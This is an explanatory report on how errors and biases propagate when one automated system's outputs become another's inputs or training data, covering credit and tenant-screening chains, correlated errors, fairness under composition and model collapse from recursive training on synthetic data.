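# Cascading errors when one automated system's outputs become another's inputs

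## How one system's output becomes another's input

Many organisations use software to make or prepare decisions, for example to judge whether a payment looks fraudulent, estimate how likely a borrower is to repay, or identify photographs that show a pedestrian. The output often goes to another program before any person sees it, and sometimes no person ever does. If the output is wrong, the error can pass to the second program. Whoever runs that program may have no way to notice the error and often cannot correct it at the source.

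An *upstream system* produces output that a *downstream system* takes as input. One system can be both, as when a credit-scoring system uses lenders' records and supplies scores to a landlord's screening tool. A *score* is a number that a system assigns to a person or item, and a *flag* is a yes-or-no mark such as "possible fraud". A *model* is a program that derives its rule from examples. A *feature* is one of the inputs from which a model computes its prediction; a lender's model might use income, existing debt and a credit score. A *label* is the answer that accompanies a training example, such as "pedestrian" for a photograph used to train a model to recognise pedestrians.

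*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes three ways systems can connect, drawn from the theory of dynamical systems. In a series connection, one algorithm's output is the next one's input. In a parallel connection, two systems receive the same input and their outputs combine. In a feedback connection, an output returns to an earlier component. Consumer credit has elements of all three: scores feed into other scores, many firms consult the same file, and a loan that a score helped secure adds new records to that file.

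### Three routes

The most direct route is for one system to use another's output as a feature when it makes a decision. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) gives an ordinary commercial example. One model estimates each customer's churn risk, the chance that the customer will leave, from demographic details and recent activity. Another model uses the estimate to rank promotions. The estimates can shift for routine reasons, such as engineers sending some traffic to a different version of the churn model or a request for activity data timing out. The ranking model still receives an estimate, and its ranking may change as a result.

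Training data offers a slower route. Suppose a shop wants a program that separates complaints from its other e-mail. The shop can pay people to mark several thousand messages, or it can have a language model mark them and train a smaller program on the result. Each mistake by the language model is then a wrong label. Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, interviewed 16 practitioners from nine organisations, and several described training on labels or text that came from models. One rated machine-written text as "silver data" at best. An error on this route outlasts the exchange that carried it. A wrong feature spoils one decision, whereas a wrong label can alter the rule that the downstream model applies to every later case, and deleting the label does nothing until someone retrains the model. (Repeated rounds of such training can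 lead to model collapse, a loss of quality or variety.)

An upstream system can also filter the data that a downstream system gets. Gopinath and colleagues interviewed an engineer who works with driving data in which people have marked the road lanes. Nobody can inspect every marking, so the team trains an initial model, runs it over the whole dataset and sends back for rework any sequences where its predictions differ sharply from the markings. The rest stay in the dataset. This catches mistakes that human reviewers couldn't get to. But the model learned from the same kind of markings, so it may repeat a mistake common to all of them instead of flagging it, and the mistake would then pass into the next round of training.

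Some filters are unplanned. When a lender's model rejects an applicant, it also excludes that applicant from the lender's future repayment data, since only people who receive loans can repay them or default. Such errors are probably the hardest to find later because they leave a gap in the data rather than a wrong entry that an auditor could look up.

### A chain from lender to landlord

Tenant screening in the United States shows how many steps the feature route can have. The chain starts with a lender, who has the loan's terms on record and may also know why a borrower fell behind. Lenders can choose to report accounts to credit bureaus, the best-known kind of *consumer reporting agency* (in US law, a firm that compiles and sells reports on people for credit, housing, jobs or insurance). According to *Key Dimensions and Processes in the U.S. Credit Reporting System* (2012), by the Consumer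 Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, each of the three largest bureaus received data from about 10,000 firms on more than 1.3 billion accounts. Most of the data came in a standard format, Metro 2, which has fields for the balance, credit limit, account status and up to 24 months of payment history, but not for the interest rate.

The reason for a reduced payment is passed on at this step only if the format has a code for it. *Consumer Credit Reporting Data* (Gibbs, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which it had none. In 2009 the US government introduced a programme that modified the mortgages of struggling homeowners. The reporting system had no way to show that a borrower was in the programme, so participants appeared as "making partial payment", which hurt their credit scores. No lender had to make a factual mistake for this to happen, because the borrowers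 were paying less than the original amount and the format left out that they had permission. After the Treasury raised the matter, the industry's trade association created a new code, and the scoring companies adjusted their algorithms to use it.

Next, the bureau matches each incoming record to a person and adds it to that person's credit file. Different people, particularly relatives, can have similar names and addresses, so a record can end up in the wrong file. Regulators and researchers have measured how often credit files contain errors. The file also omits much of a person's financial life, including income, assets and loans from relatives. Gibbs and colleagues list missed rent among the debts that may be absent, even though landlords will eventually use the result.

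A scoring model then reduces the file to a number. According to the CFPB, the most common credit scores rank people by how likely they are to fall 90 days behind on a new loan within two years. The score doesn't show the individual accounts or which entry lowered it. FICO scores, the dominant brand, generally run from 300 to 850. In the CFPB's hypothetical examples, a bank card 30 days overdue takes 90 to 110 points off a FICO score of 780, but only 60 to 80 points off a score of 680. A false report of a late payment would therefore lower the score more for the person with the cleaner record. Some errors in the file, such as a misspelt maiden name, seldom affect the score.

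The tenant score comes next. *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (Kelley, 2023), a federal judge's ruling in a lawsuit against the screening company SafeRent Solutions, describes one such score, setting out the facts as the plaintiffs alleged them. SafeRent's algorithm combines credit history, bankruptcy records, overdue accounts, eviction history and other factors into a number between 200 and 800, which is supposed to measure how risky a lease with the applicant would be. The plaintiffs say the applicant's credit score and credit history count for a significant part of it. The company does not disclose its weights or its specific sources. The calculation leaves out housing vouchers, under which a public agency pays part of the rent directly to the landlord. For Mary Louis, one of the plaintiffs, the voucher covered about 69% of the rent.

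SafeRent compares the applicant's score with a minimum the landlord chose in advance, then recommends accepting, declining or accepting with conditions. The recommendation also leaves out how far the score was from the minimum. If the minimum is 500 and the landlord has set no conditional range, applicants with scores of 499 and 210 both get "decline".

Many screening tools give the landlord only a score or a yes-or-no recommendation, without the reason (Shelterforce, 2025). Landlords who do get the background report may not rely on it much. TechEquity's *Screened Out of Housing* (2024) found that almost two-thirds of surveyed landlords had received reports with some AI-generated score or recommendation, and that they often relied more heavily on the score alone. A person at the end of the chain can still stop an error if the landlord allows it. When Louis tried to appeal with references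 from a landlord and an employer, the management company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result. Monica Douglas, the other individual plaintiff, appealed a different housing provider's refusal with help from a local advocacy group, and the provider reversed its decision.

In a settlement approved by a judge in November 2024, SafeRent agreed to pay more than $2.2 million without admitting fault (Fortune, 2024). It also agreed to stop issuing "approve" or "decline" recommendations based on its score for voucher holders unless civil rights experts had validated the model for fairness, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*. The case illustrates this route well, though the complaint was that accurate credit data are a poor guide to whether a voucher holder's rent will be paid, not that anyone's credit file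 contained a false entry. Accurate data used for a purpose they don't suit can cause errors in later systems as readily as inaccurate data can.

### Names for the problem

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) draws on experience at Google to catalogue the maintenance problems of machine learning. "Technical debt" is a metaphor for the extra work a team faces later because it took shortcuts earlier. One source of this debt is the *undeclared consumer*, a system that uses a model's output without the knowledge of the team that runs the model. This can happen when a team writes its model's predictions to a log or a shared file and engineers elsewhere begin to use them as inputs without telling anyone. The upstream team then cannot predict what a change to its model will break, because it does not know who depends on the model.

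A *correction cascade* begins when a team has a model for one problem and needs a model for a slightly different one. As a shortcut, the team trains a small model that takes the existing model's output and learns a correction. Someone later adds a correction to the correction. Each added model learns to correct the errors of the one before it, which can lead to what the paper calls an "improvement deadlock", in which making any one component more accurate makes the whole system worse.

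Suppose an upstream model underestimates delivery times by ten minutes, and a downstream model has learned from past deliveries to add ten minutes. If the upstream team fixes its model without telling the downstream team, the downstream estimates become ten minutes too long. The downstream team can protect itself by using a frozen copy of the upstream output until it has tested the new version, though the copy becomes outdated in the meantime. Sculley and colleagues also object to systems that pass along predictions as bare numbers, with no details of the model that produced them or how to use them. The lender-to-landlord chain largely fits this description. Their paper reports engineering experience and does not measure how common these patterns are.

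A similar term, *data cascades*, is broader. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, use it for compounding events in which a problem with data causes harm later on. They interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States and East and West Africa, working in fields such as health, farming and credit. Of these, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more. The triggers were contact with a messy physical world (54.7%), too little expertise in the field of application (43.4%), conflicting incentives (32.1%) and poor documentation between organisations (20.8%). In one example, developers used clean images to train models that detect eye disease, and the models failed in use when specks of dust appeared in the pictures. The percentages are based on practitioners' reports about their own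 work, and the researchers recruited the sample partly through personal contacts, so they are not rates for AI projects in general.

Sambasivan and colleagues use "upstream" and "downstream" for stages in the development of one system, with data collection upstream and deployment downstream. A data cascade needs only one model and can start outside any automated system, for example with dust on a lens. Data cascades overlap with the subject of this report when the faulty data came from another model. The two problems also share an organisational cause. Gopinath and colleagues heard that teams own individual sources, models or checks but nobody owns the chain connecting them, so a defect can pass through several stages that each look correct before anyone notices it.

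Lawyers and fairness researchers have a third term, *cascading algorithmic bias*. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) uses it for discrimination in one score that passes into the systems that use that score. The paper analyses 15 civil enforcement actions in the United States, including lawsuits, settlements and complaints to regulators. Its main example is a credit score that carries the effects of redlining, the old practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, often Black ones, and that is then used in automated hiring, insurance pricing and housing decisions. To prove such a case, an investigator has to show that the original score is biased and how the bias builds up along the chain. Chien and colleagues found no established research framework or measurement technique for showing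 this build-up.

Their cases show that investigators run into these chains, but not how much bias a chain adds, and most of the facts in them are allegations. The heading is also loose. It includes the pharmacy company Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system produced over 900 alerts in five days from a single enrolled image, but that is mainly a case of one system making many errors. It also includes Workday, a hiring platform with more than 10,000 business customers, where many employers use one screening tool that faces claims of discrimination.

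### Three meanings of "compounding"

Writers on all these subjects say that errors compound, which can mean at least three things. In the weakest sense, an error is *passed on*. If a lender reports a late payment by mistake, the credit score is too low, and so the tenant score is too low. The error doesn't have to grow, and it may make no difference to the landlord's decision if the tenant score still clears the minimum.

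An error can also grow from one step to the next, depending on how it is measured. For a single applicant, a minimum score can turn a difference of a few points into the loss of an apartment, or into no difference at all. For a population, one measure is the share of people each step treats wrongly, and another is the gap between two groups before and after a step. A downstream model might reduce the average error while widening the gap between groups, so a claim that a chain amplifies error is hard to assess without knowing which measure it uses.

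Compounding can also mean that several systems share an error. If three landlords use the same tenant score and the same minimum, all three will reject an applicant whose score is wrongly below it. The error doesn't grow from one landlord to the next, but the applicant runs out of options sooner than if the three had judged independently. Errors that two systems tend to make on the same cases are called *correlated errors*. The extreme outcome is *systemic exclusion*, in which every decision-maker a person applies to rejects them. Sculley and colleagues describe a related effect inside a single product. Combining several models often works well because their errors are uncorrelated, so improving one model can make the combination less accurate if its remaining errors coincide more with those of the others.

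Each meaning calls for different evidence. Following one record from system to system can be enough to show that an error was passed on. Showing that an error grew requires the same measure before and after a step. Detecting a shared error requires comparing the same people's outcomes across several decision-makers. An individual landlord would struggle to do that, with only one refusal on file for each unsuccessful applicant.

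## Theory: errors passing through a chain of models

The simplest way to predict how often a chain will fail is to multiply. Suppose five systems run in sequence and each is right 95% of the time. If their errors are independent and no step repairs an earlier mistake, the chance that all five are right is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 77%. Nearly a quarter of cases go wrong somewhere, although each step fails only one time in 20. With 20 such steps, only 36% of cases come through without an error. For steps with error rates e₁ to eₙ, the formula is:

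chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ)

Some processes behave roughly like this. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) examines a kind of carry that language models often get wrong when they add long numbers. It proposes that a model has the same chance of error at every such carry, regardless of what happened at earlier ones. In sums with exactly 15 of these carries, several models' errors fitted that pattern.

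Unless the five systems' errors are independent, their accuracy figures give only a range for the accuracy of the chain. The chain is right 95% of the time if all five systems fail on the same cases, and 75% of the time if no two ever fail on the same case. Testing each system separately won't show where in this range the chain falls.

A chain can also do worse than the formula predicts, because the formula leaves out mistakes made between steps. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from addition. A program splits 1160 + 2245 into 11 + 22 and 60 + 45, gets the correct answers 33 and 105, and joins them as 33105. The right answer is 3405. The joining rule failed because it couldn't carry the 1 from 105 into the next block. A similar error affected the struggling homeowners whose agreed lower payments had no code in the credit reporting format.

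If people use the intermediate results as well as the final one, inherited errors count too. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) tested language models on long calculations in which later steps reuse earlier results, some of which had dropped out of the limited window of information available to the model. Accuracy in one condition was 16.1%, but would have been 36% if missing results had been the only source of error. In one run of 64 steps, 19 steps were wrong because a result was missing and another 26 because they used an earlier result that was wrong. The model made no new calculation errors.

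### Errors that shrink

Other chains do better than multiplication predicts. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts by adding stages that restore a damaged signal. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) applies this idea to chains of small language models. Regular restoration can keep error bounded in a chain of any length, provided each restoring step has an error rate lower than the error accumulated since the last restoration. A checker that errs 10% of the time could therefore help after five of the steps above, which accumulate 23% error, but not after one. The paper also recommends concentrating checks on early steps. Later steps have more chances to enlarge an early error, though the multiplication formula doesn't capture this because its product is the same in any order.

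Fresh data can have the same effect as a checker. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) models self-driving vehicles, where new sensor readings constantly replace old ones. In its equations, an upstream error immediately raises the risk of a downstream error, and the added risk then decays exponentially. Errors last longer in credit files, because a new payment record doesn't overwrite a false old one.

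*ReCAPA* (2026) defines an *error propagation rate* as the chance of an error a given number of steps after a first error, minus the chance of an error at the same point if the first hadn't occurred. A large positive value means the error cascades, a value near zero means the chain keeps it from spreading, and a negative value can mean the system becomes more reliable after a mistake.

*QUIVER* (Nilayam and Nayak, 2026) measured how much changes grew or shrank as they passed through two commercial conversational systems, each made of several language-model calls. For each link, it divided the size of the change in the downstream output by the size of the accompanying upstream change. In the first system, changes shrank on average at four of the six links. At the other two, most changes still shrank, but 12% to 23% grew by more than 50%, and a few grew about sevenfold. The second system was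 much more sensitive, with average ratios as high as 9.

The ratios multiply along a path, so a later link can undo an earlier one's amplification. In the first system, changes in the component that rewrites the user's question grew by a factor of 1.13 at the search step, but only 0.37 of the original change reached the final answer. Nilayam and Nayak measured changes rather than errors, and a changed answer may be as good as the original.

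The effect of an upstream error also depends on how heavily the downstream model relies on that input. Hasan and Kelly (2020), in *Bayesian Stress Testing of Models in a Classification Hierarchy*, built a toy system in which two models feed a third, then retrained each upstream model on random labels. Retraining the first lowered the system's ability to rank cases correctly by about 2%, while retraining the second reduced it to chance.

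Adding steps can improve accuracy, since a short step may be easier to get right than a long one. In *Generative Forecasting from Coarse Observations*, Spitzer, Abati and colleagues (2026) split forecasts of simulated fluids and waves into a series of shorter forecasts. This cut the error by factors of 2.3 to 5.7 in four of five physical systems. In the fifth, where the direct forecast was easy to learn, every added step made the result worse. They also showed that even a chain of perfect steps can lose information, because each step receives only a coarse summary. Similarly, a system that receives only a credit score lacks the details behind it, even if the score is accurate.

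### Two flags from one record

Shared errors are especially harmful when a downstream system treats agreement as confirmation. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 people have committed fraud (this share is the *base rate*). A fraud flag that catches 90% of the true cases and wrongly marks 2% of everyone else will mark 90 of the 100 true cases and 198 of the other 9,900 people. Only 90 of the 288 flagged people are true cases, so a flag is right about 31% of the time. Most flags are wrong because the 2% error rate applies to 99 times as many people as the 90% success rate.

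Suppose a downstream system receives flags from two agencies, each with these error rates, and treats them as independent. If they were independent, both agencies would flag 81 true cases and about 4 other people, so the system computes a 95% chance that a person with both flags is a true case. But if the second agency copied the first agency's record, all 288 people have both flags and the chance is still 31%. The system's calculation implies that about 13 of the 288 are innocent, when 198 are.

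In the same example, the odds of fraud before any flag are 1 to 99. An independent flag multiplies them by 45, which is 0.90 divided by 0.02, so one flag gives 45 to 99 and two give 2,025 to 99. The mistake is to multiply by 45 again when the second flag is a copy, which should leave the odds unchanged. Partial copying also removes most of the benefit of a second flag. If the second agency copies the first in a random half of cases and judges independently in the rest, about 46% of people with two flags are true cases.

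Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, use a standard formula for how many independent sources a set of correlated ones is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of sources and r is the average correlation between their errors, which they and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found to be substantial among language models. Two sources count as 2 independent sources if r is 0, 1.33 if r is 0.5, and 1 if r is 1. The formula describes how much averaging the sources reduces random variation, not the chance that a particular flag is right, which also depends on the base rate.

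Engineers who combine sensor readings call this problem double counting. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that two streams of measurements may rely on the same map, or that one may already contain readings from the other. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) illustrates the effect with two estimates that each have a variance of 1. Combining them as if they were independent gives a variance of 0.5, but if one is a copy of the other, the true variance is still 1. A method called covariance intersection avoids this false gain by combining estimates in a way that doesn't understate the variance, however dependent they are. In this example it leaves the variance at 1, but it would also do so if the sources were independent and the gain were real.

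The equivalent for flags would be to count two flags as one until someone shows that they rest on separate evidence. That requires a record of where each flag came from, which a yes-or-no mark doesn't include.

### Cut-offs

When a chain ends in a yes-or-no decision, the harm from an error depends on how many cases are close to the cut-off. Suppose a landlord accepts tenant scores of at least 500, and an upstream fault lowers every score by 20 points. The landlord still accepts an applicant whose correct score is 700, and would have refused one at 450 anyway. The fault changes the decision only for applicants with correct scores from 500 to 519. If 5% of applicants are in that range, the decision stays the same for the other 95%, but the landlord wrongly refuses the 5%, just as if the error had been 300 points.

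The average error in points is therefore a poor measure of harm. An error of the same size in everyone's score can also affect groups unequally, because it will reverse more decisions in a group whose scores cluster just above the cut-off.

Cut-offs in the middle of a chain work the same way. In the first of the two systems that Nilayam and Nayak studied, a planning component chooses what the system does next. In some runs its output changed by only about 0.01 overall, on a scale where 0 means identical, but the change included a category that determined which components ran afterwards. When they deliberately altered the rewritten question, they saw no runs change path for alterations below about 0.25, while 37.5% of runs above that level took a different path. The threshold's location is uncertain because few of their alterations were smaller than 0.4.

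A rough measure of harm follows from the cut-off argument:

wrong decisions ≈ cases per day × error rate × days to detection × share near a cut-off

Suppose a firm scores 2,000 applicants a day, gets 1% of the scores wrong (the error rate), and takes 30 days to notice. It produces 600 wrong scores. If 5% of applicants are close enough to the cut-off for the error to change the decision, about 30 decisions will be wrong. Halving either the error rate or the detection time would halve the number of wrong decisions. This is relevant to incidents such as the credit bureau Equifax's miscalculation of scores in 2022.

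The estimate is crude. It assumes that wrong scores are no more common near the cut-off than elsewhere, and it counts a lost apartment the same as a short delay. It also assumes that a wrong score does no further harm once detected, though it may remain in other firms' records. If several downstream systems use the score, each needs its own estimate because their cut-offs may differ.

### Learning to discount a noisy input

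Learning from examples partly protects a downstream model against a poor input. Suppose a lender's model predicts default from an upstream score, and half of the variation in that score is random noise. Training on past repayments makes the model react to the score about half as strongly as it would to a noise-free one. The noise still makes the model worse at separating good borrowers from bad ones, but its predictions are *calibrated*, meaning that among people to whom it assigns a 10% risk, about 10% default.

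The protection depends on the noise staying the same. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in medicine in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*. For example, researchers might develop a model using patients' weights measured on a scale, and doctors might later use it with self-reported weights. In the study's calculations and simulations, measurement noise that stayed the same between development and use weakened the model's predictions. A change in measurement could also spoil its calibration, sometimes enough to make the model clinically useless.

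If the upstream team in the lending example suddenly removes the noise, the lender's model still applies the discount it learned and reacts at half strength, so it underestimates the risk of the worst applicants and overestimates that of the best. If the noise increases instead, the same discount is too small and the model's predictions become too extreme. An input can also disappear. Sculley and colleagues describe a model that continues to rely on old product numbers after a company introduces new ones, until someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers.

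Retraining can restore the right discount, but it needs new outcomes. A lender that predicts default within two years may have to wait that long to observe them in full. *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* (Luijken, Song and Groenwold, 2022) proposes estimating, before a model is put into use, how much an expected change in measurement would harm its predictive performance. The paper illustrates the method with a model that predicts diabetes risk from body mass index.

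When a model gives less weight to an error-prone score from an earlier model, the discount works only on average, even if it is well calibrated. It doesn't identify which scores are wrong, so an applicant with a false late payment on file still looks riskier than they are. The discount also fails if the training labels contain the same error as the input.

### When a better upstream model does harm

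Retraining a downstream model doesn't always prevent the harm from an upstream update. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, define a *self-defeating improvement* as an update that makes an upstream model more accurate on its own test but makes a downstream model less accurate, even after engineers retrain it. This is a stronger claim than the warning by Sculley and colleagues about silent updates, which concerns downstream models that nobody has adjusted.

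Wu and colleagues take the gap between the downstream model's error and the lowest error achievable by any system, and split it into three parts:

excess downstream error = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error

*Upstream error* is the error that would remain if the downstream team made the best possible use of the upstream output. It can rise if an update to the upstream model removes information that the downstream task needs. For example, a model might get better at separating cats from dogs by representing all dogs almost identically, which would make it much harder for a downstream model to identify breeds.

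*Approximation error* arises when the downstream model is too simple to express the best rule. Wu and colleagues illustrate it with an upstream model that places items on a plane and a downstream model that can only separate them with a straight line. More accurate positions can make a curved boundary necessary, and then the downstream model does worse.

*Estimation error* comes from imperfect training, particularly on too few examples. The downstream model might be able to express the better rule, but the rule may be too complicated to learn from the available data. An update can reduce the upstream model's own error while increasing any of the three types of error.

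A system with two upstream models can also fail when one of them improves, because their errors may have been cancelling. Suppose one model estimates how much of a household's known monthly spending goes on groceries, and another estimates the rest. If the first is $40 too high, the second is $40 too low, and a budgeting program that adds them gets the right total. An engineer then installs a grocery model that is typically only $10 off, but its errors are unrelated to the other model's, so they no longer cancel the $40 error. Retraining the budgeting program may help, but it can't recover the exact total from these two inputs. Wu and colleagues call the resulting loss *upstream compatibility error*. It can also arise when an update makes one upstream model's predictions match the other's, so that the downstream model loses information that only one of them used to supply.

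The idea was tested on a system like one a self-driving car might use. A pair of cameras photographs a street, and an upstream model estimates each point's *disparity*, the shift in its position between the two images. Nearby objects shift more than distant ones, so a simple formula converts disparity into depth. Two downstream models use the resulting three-dimensional picture to detect cars and pedestrians.

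The original upstream model was trained to minimise errors in depth, and the new one to minimise errors in disparity. On the upstream test, which measured disparity, the average error improved from 1.28 to 1.21. Wu and colleagues then retrained the car detector on the new output, and its average precision, a score out of 100 for finding cars without false detections, fell from 39.91 to 38.75. The score of a second type of car detector fell from 33.64 to 32.78.

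The likely reason is that a model could score better on the upstream test by improving at short range, where accuracy mattered less to the downstream task. A one-pixel error changes the estimated depth by about 2% for a nearby object with a correct disparity of 50 pixels, but by about a sixth for a distant object with a correct disparity of 5 pixels. The new model was more accurate within 20 metres, where the error fell from 1.32 to 1.21, but less accurate beyond that, where most of the cars were.

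Pedestrian detection got worse for a different reason. The test included only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new disparities were better, yet one detector's score fell from 34.42 to 27.64, while the other's barely changed on this measure. The training data also included distant pedestrians, whose shapes had become noisier, which probably made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When Wu and colleagues trained the detectors only on nearby pedestrians, the new upstream model helped: the first detector's score rose from 30.53 to 34.20 and the second's from 44.10 to 46.14.

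This is one case study on one dataset, and the loss in car detection was small. With perfect disparities the first car detector would have scored 68.06, so better upstream models could still help a great deal. It also seems that the new model was not really better, since the upstream team had picked a poor test. But when an upstream team has many downstream users, no single test suits them all.

### Why fair parts can make an unfair chain

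Wu and colleagues leave open whether making an upstream model fairer could make a downstream model less fair. Earlier theory had shown that a system made entirely of fair parts can be unfair. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) mainly uses a definition called *individual fairness*, under which similar people must have similar chances of a good outcome. The gap between two people's chances must be no larger than the task-relevant difference between them, with both measured from 0 to 1.

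One of their examples is a web page with room for a single advertisement. Suppose an employer has an 80% chance of bidding to show a job advertisement to each of two equally qualified people. A grocery service has a 50% chance of bidding for the first person and a 10% chance of bidding for the second, because the first is more likely to want deliveries. If the grocery service wins whenever both bid, the first person sees the job advertisement 40% of the time and the second sees it 72% of the time, even though each advertiser was fair by the standard of its own task.

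Dwork and Ilvento prove that any rule for settling such contests gives unfair results for some pair of fair bidders, though not necessarily for every pair. Their remedy is to pick one advertiser at random first, then let only that advertiser decide whether to bid, but this means each advertiser reaches fewer people.

Checks on broad groups can miss the problem. If the employer notices that too few women see its advertisement, it can bid more for all women. But a household-goods advertiser may be outbidding it for new mothers, so the extra advertisements go to other women. The totals for men and women then match, even though new mothers still rarely see the advertisement. The employer also may not be allowed to collect data on who is a parent.

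Several fair decisions about the same person can also add up to an unfair result. Suppose one student has a 10% chance at each of five colleges and another has a 20% chance, a gap that matches the difference in their qualifications. If the colleges decide independently, the students' chances of at least one offer are 41% and 67%, so the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 26. The gap doesn't always widen like this. Dwork and Ilvento show that adding a fair college to a set whose combined result is already fair preserves fairness if the set and the new college each give every student at least an even chance of an offer.

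Dwork and Ilvento give a different example for groups, in which everyone in group B has a 75% chance of acceptance. In group A, half the members are certain of acceptance and half have a 50% chance, so both groups average 75%. After two independent applications, 93.75% of group B and 87.5% of group A have at least one acceptance. Dwork and Ilvento treat this partly as a defect of group measures, because individuals' chances have moved closer together. But the result still matters to someone worried about systemic exclusion, since members of group A are now twice as likely as members of group B to have no acceptance.

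In hiring, one stage often filters people for the next. *Fair Pipelines* (2017) shows when gaps multiply across two stages. If qualified men are 1.1 times as likely as qualified women to get an interview, and among qualified people who are interviewed, men are 1.2 times as likely as women to get the job, then qualified men are 1.32 times as likely as qualified women to be hired overall. The second ratio must be measured among people who passed the first stage, because testing the hiring stage on all applicants could give a different number.

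Much larger gaps are possible when a later stage compares people with one another. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) considers a company that hires teams and later promotes the best performer on each. If the company nearly always places minority employees beside a more qualified colleague, perhaps to give them a mentor, they will seldom be promoted. Separate audits of hiring and promotion would still find nothing wrong if hiring gave equally qualified people equal chances of a job and promotion treated members of each team fairly.

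*Practical Compositional Fairness* (Sinha and Beutel, 2021) sets out conditions under which fair parts combine safely in systems that rank recommendations. For the hiring problem, Dwork and colleagues propose that the first step should give similar people similar chances of joining each kind of team. The company can choose its promotion rule later, as long as the people who designed the hiring step knew what kinds of rule to expect. Anticipating those rules may be feasible within one company, but it is much harder for a credit bureau or scoring firm that doesn't know every system that uses its output.

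## Theory: models trained on the outputs of other models

One model's outputs can also become another's training data. The shop's complaint filter, which learned from a language model's labels, might label the messages that train its replacement. Researchers call training data produced by a model *synthetic data*. Their theorems about repeated training on such data seem to conflict. Under some assumptions the models become useless, under others the error levels off, and in one case training a model on its own output makes it more accurate.

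### Fitting a distribution to its own samples

Suppose adult height follows a normal distribution, a bell-shaped curve fully described by its mean and variance. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. A researcher measures n people and calculates the mean and variance of their heights. Those two numbers are the first model. The researcher uses it to generate n artificial heights, discards the real ones, fits a second model to the artificial heights, and repeats the process with the second model.

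Each fit tends to underestimate the variance a little, because the points in a sample are closer to their own mean than to the true one. If the true variance is V, the sample mean varies around the true mean with variance V/n, and on average the fitted variance is too low by exactly that amount:

expected variance after one fit = V − V/n = V(1 − 1/n)

The next model starts from the smaller variance and loses the same fraction again:

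expected variance after k fits = V(1 − 1/n)ᵏ

With n = 100, each round removes 1% of the remaining variance. About 37% is left after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500. The mean also drifts, because each model's mean is the previous model's mean plus a new sampling error. After 100 rounds it is typically about 0.8 of the original standard deviation from the true mean. Eventually the model produces the same height every time, and that height is no better an estimate of the true mean than the height of one randomly chosen person.

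Dividing by n − 1 instead of n, the standard correction for the low variance, doesn't prevent the collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the corrected variance stays constant on average but eventually goes to zero in every run. This happens because the random changes multiply. A variance that rises by 10% and then falls by 10% ends at 99% of where it started. The variance therefore shrinks in most runs, while a few runs in which it becomes very large keep the average constant. For the same reason, the 37% figure for the uncorrected method overstates how much variance a typical run retains. About half of all runs would have less than 13% left.

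Suresh and colleagues find that the number of rounds the collapse takes grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples per round. With a million samples per round, 100 rounds would remove only about 0.01% of the expected variance. Sampling error alone is therefore a weak reason to expect trouble in models trained on huge datasets. Systematic bias in the fitting method is more worrying. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) shows that it speeds up the collapse.

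Rare cases disappear first. Suppose the variance of the heights has fallen to 37% of its original value and the mean hasn't moved. Heights more than one original standard deviation from the mean are now about three times rarer, and those more than three original standard deviations away are nearly 4,000 times rarer, going from one in 370 to about one in 1.4 million.

For words the loss can be sudden and permanent. Suppose a model picks words at the frequencies it observed and generates a new text as long as the original. A word that occurred once in the original has about a 37% chance of being absent from the new text, compared with about one in 22,000 for a word that occurred ten times. Once a word is absent, the next model gives it a frequency of zero and can never produce it again. For a word that occurred c times in the original data, Suresh and colleagues prove that

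chance of surviving k rounds ≥ 1 − e^(−c/k)

A word that occurred 500 times has at least a 99% chance of lasting 100 rounds. For a word that occurred five times in a large body of text, the chance is bounded between 5% and 14%.

### Replacing old data or keeping it

These examples discard all earlier data in every round. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) finds that a simple statistical model of language also always collapses if its training data are entirely synthetic. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that when a normal distribution is repeatedly fitted to samples from the previous fit, some variance survives only if the sample size grows faster than in proportion to the number of rounds. With samples of 100, 200, 300 and so on, successive rounds lose 1/100, 1/200, 1/300 and so on of the remaining variance. These fractions shrink, but their sum grows without limit, so the variance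 still goes to zero.

Keeping the old data changes the result. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, analyse linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs. The first model learns from real examples. It then generates new answers for the same inputs, with fresh random noise added, and the next model learns from those. If E is the first model's expected squared error, the error after r rounds is

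replacing the data: E × r

keeping all the data: E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/r²)

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. After 100 rounds, replacement has multiplied the error by 100, while accumulation has raised it by less than two-thirds. Accumulation limits the error because the data from round r make up only 1/r of the accumulated set. Their noise therefore shifts the fitted weights by only 1/r as much, and the squared error it adds is 1/r² as large.

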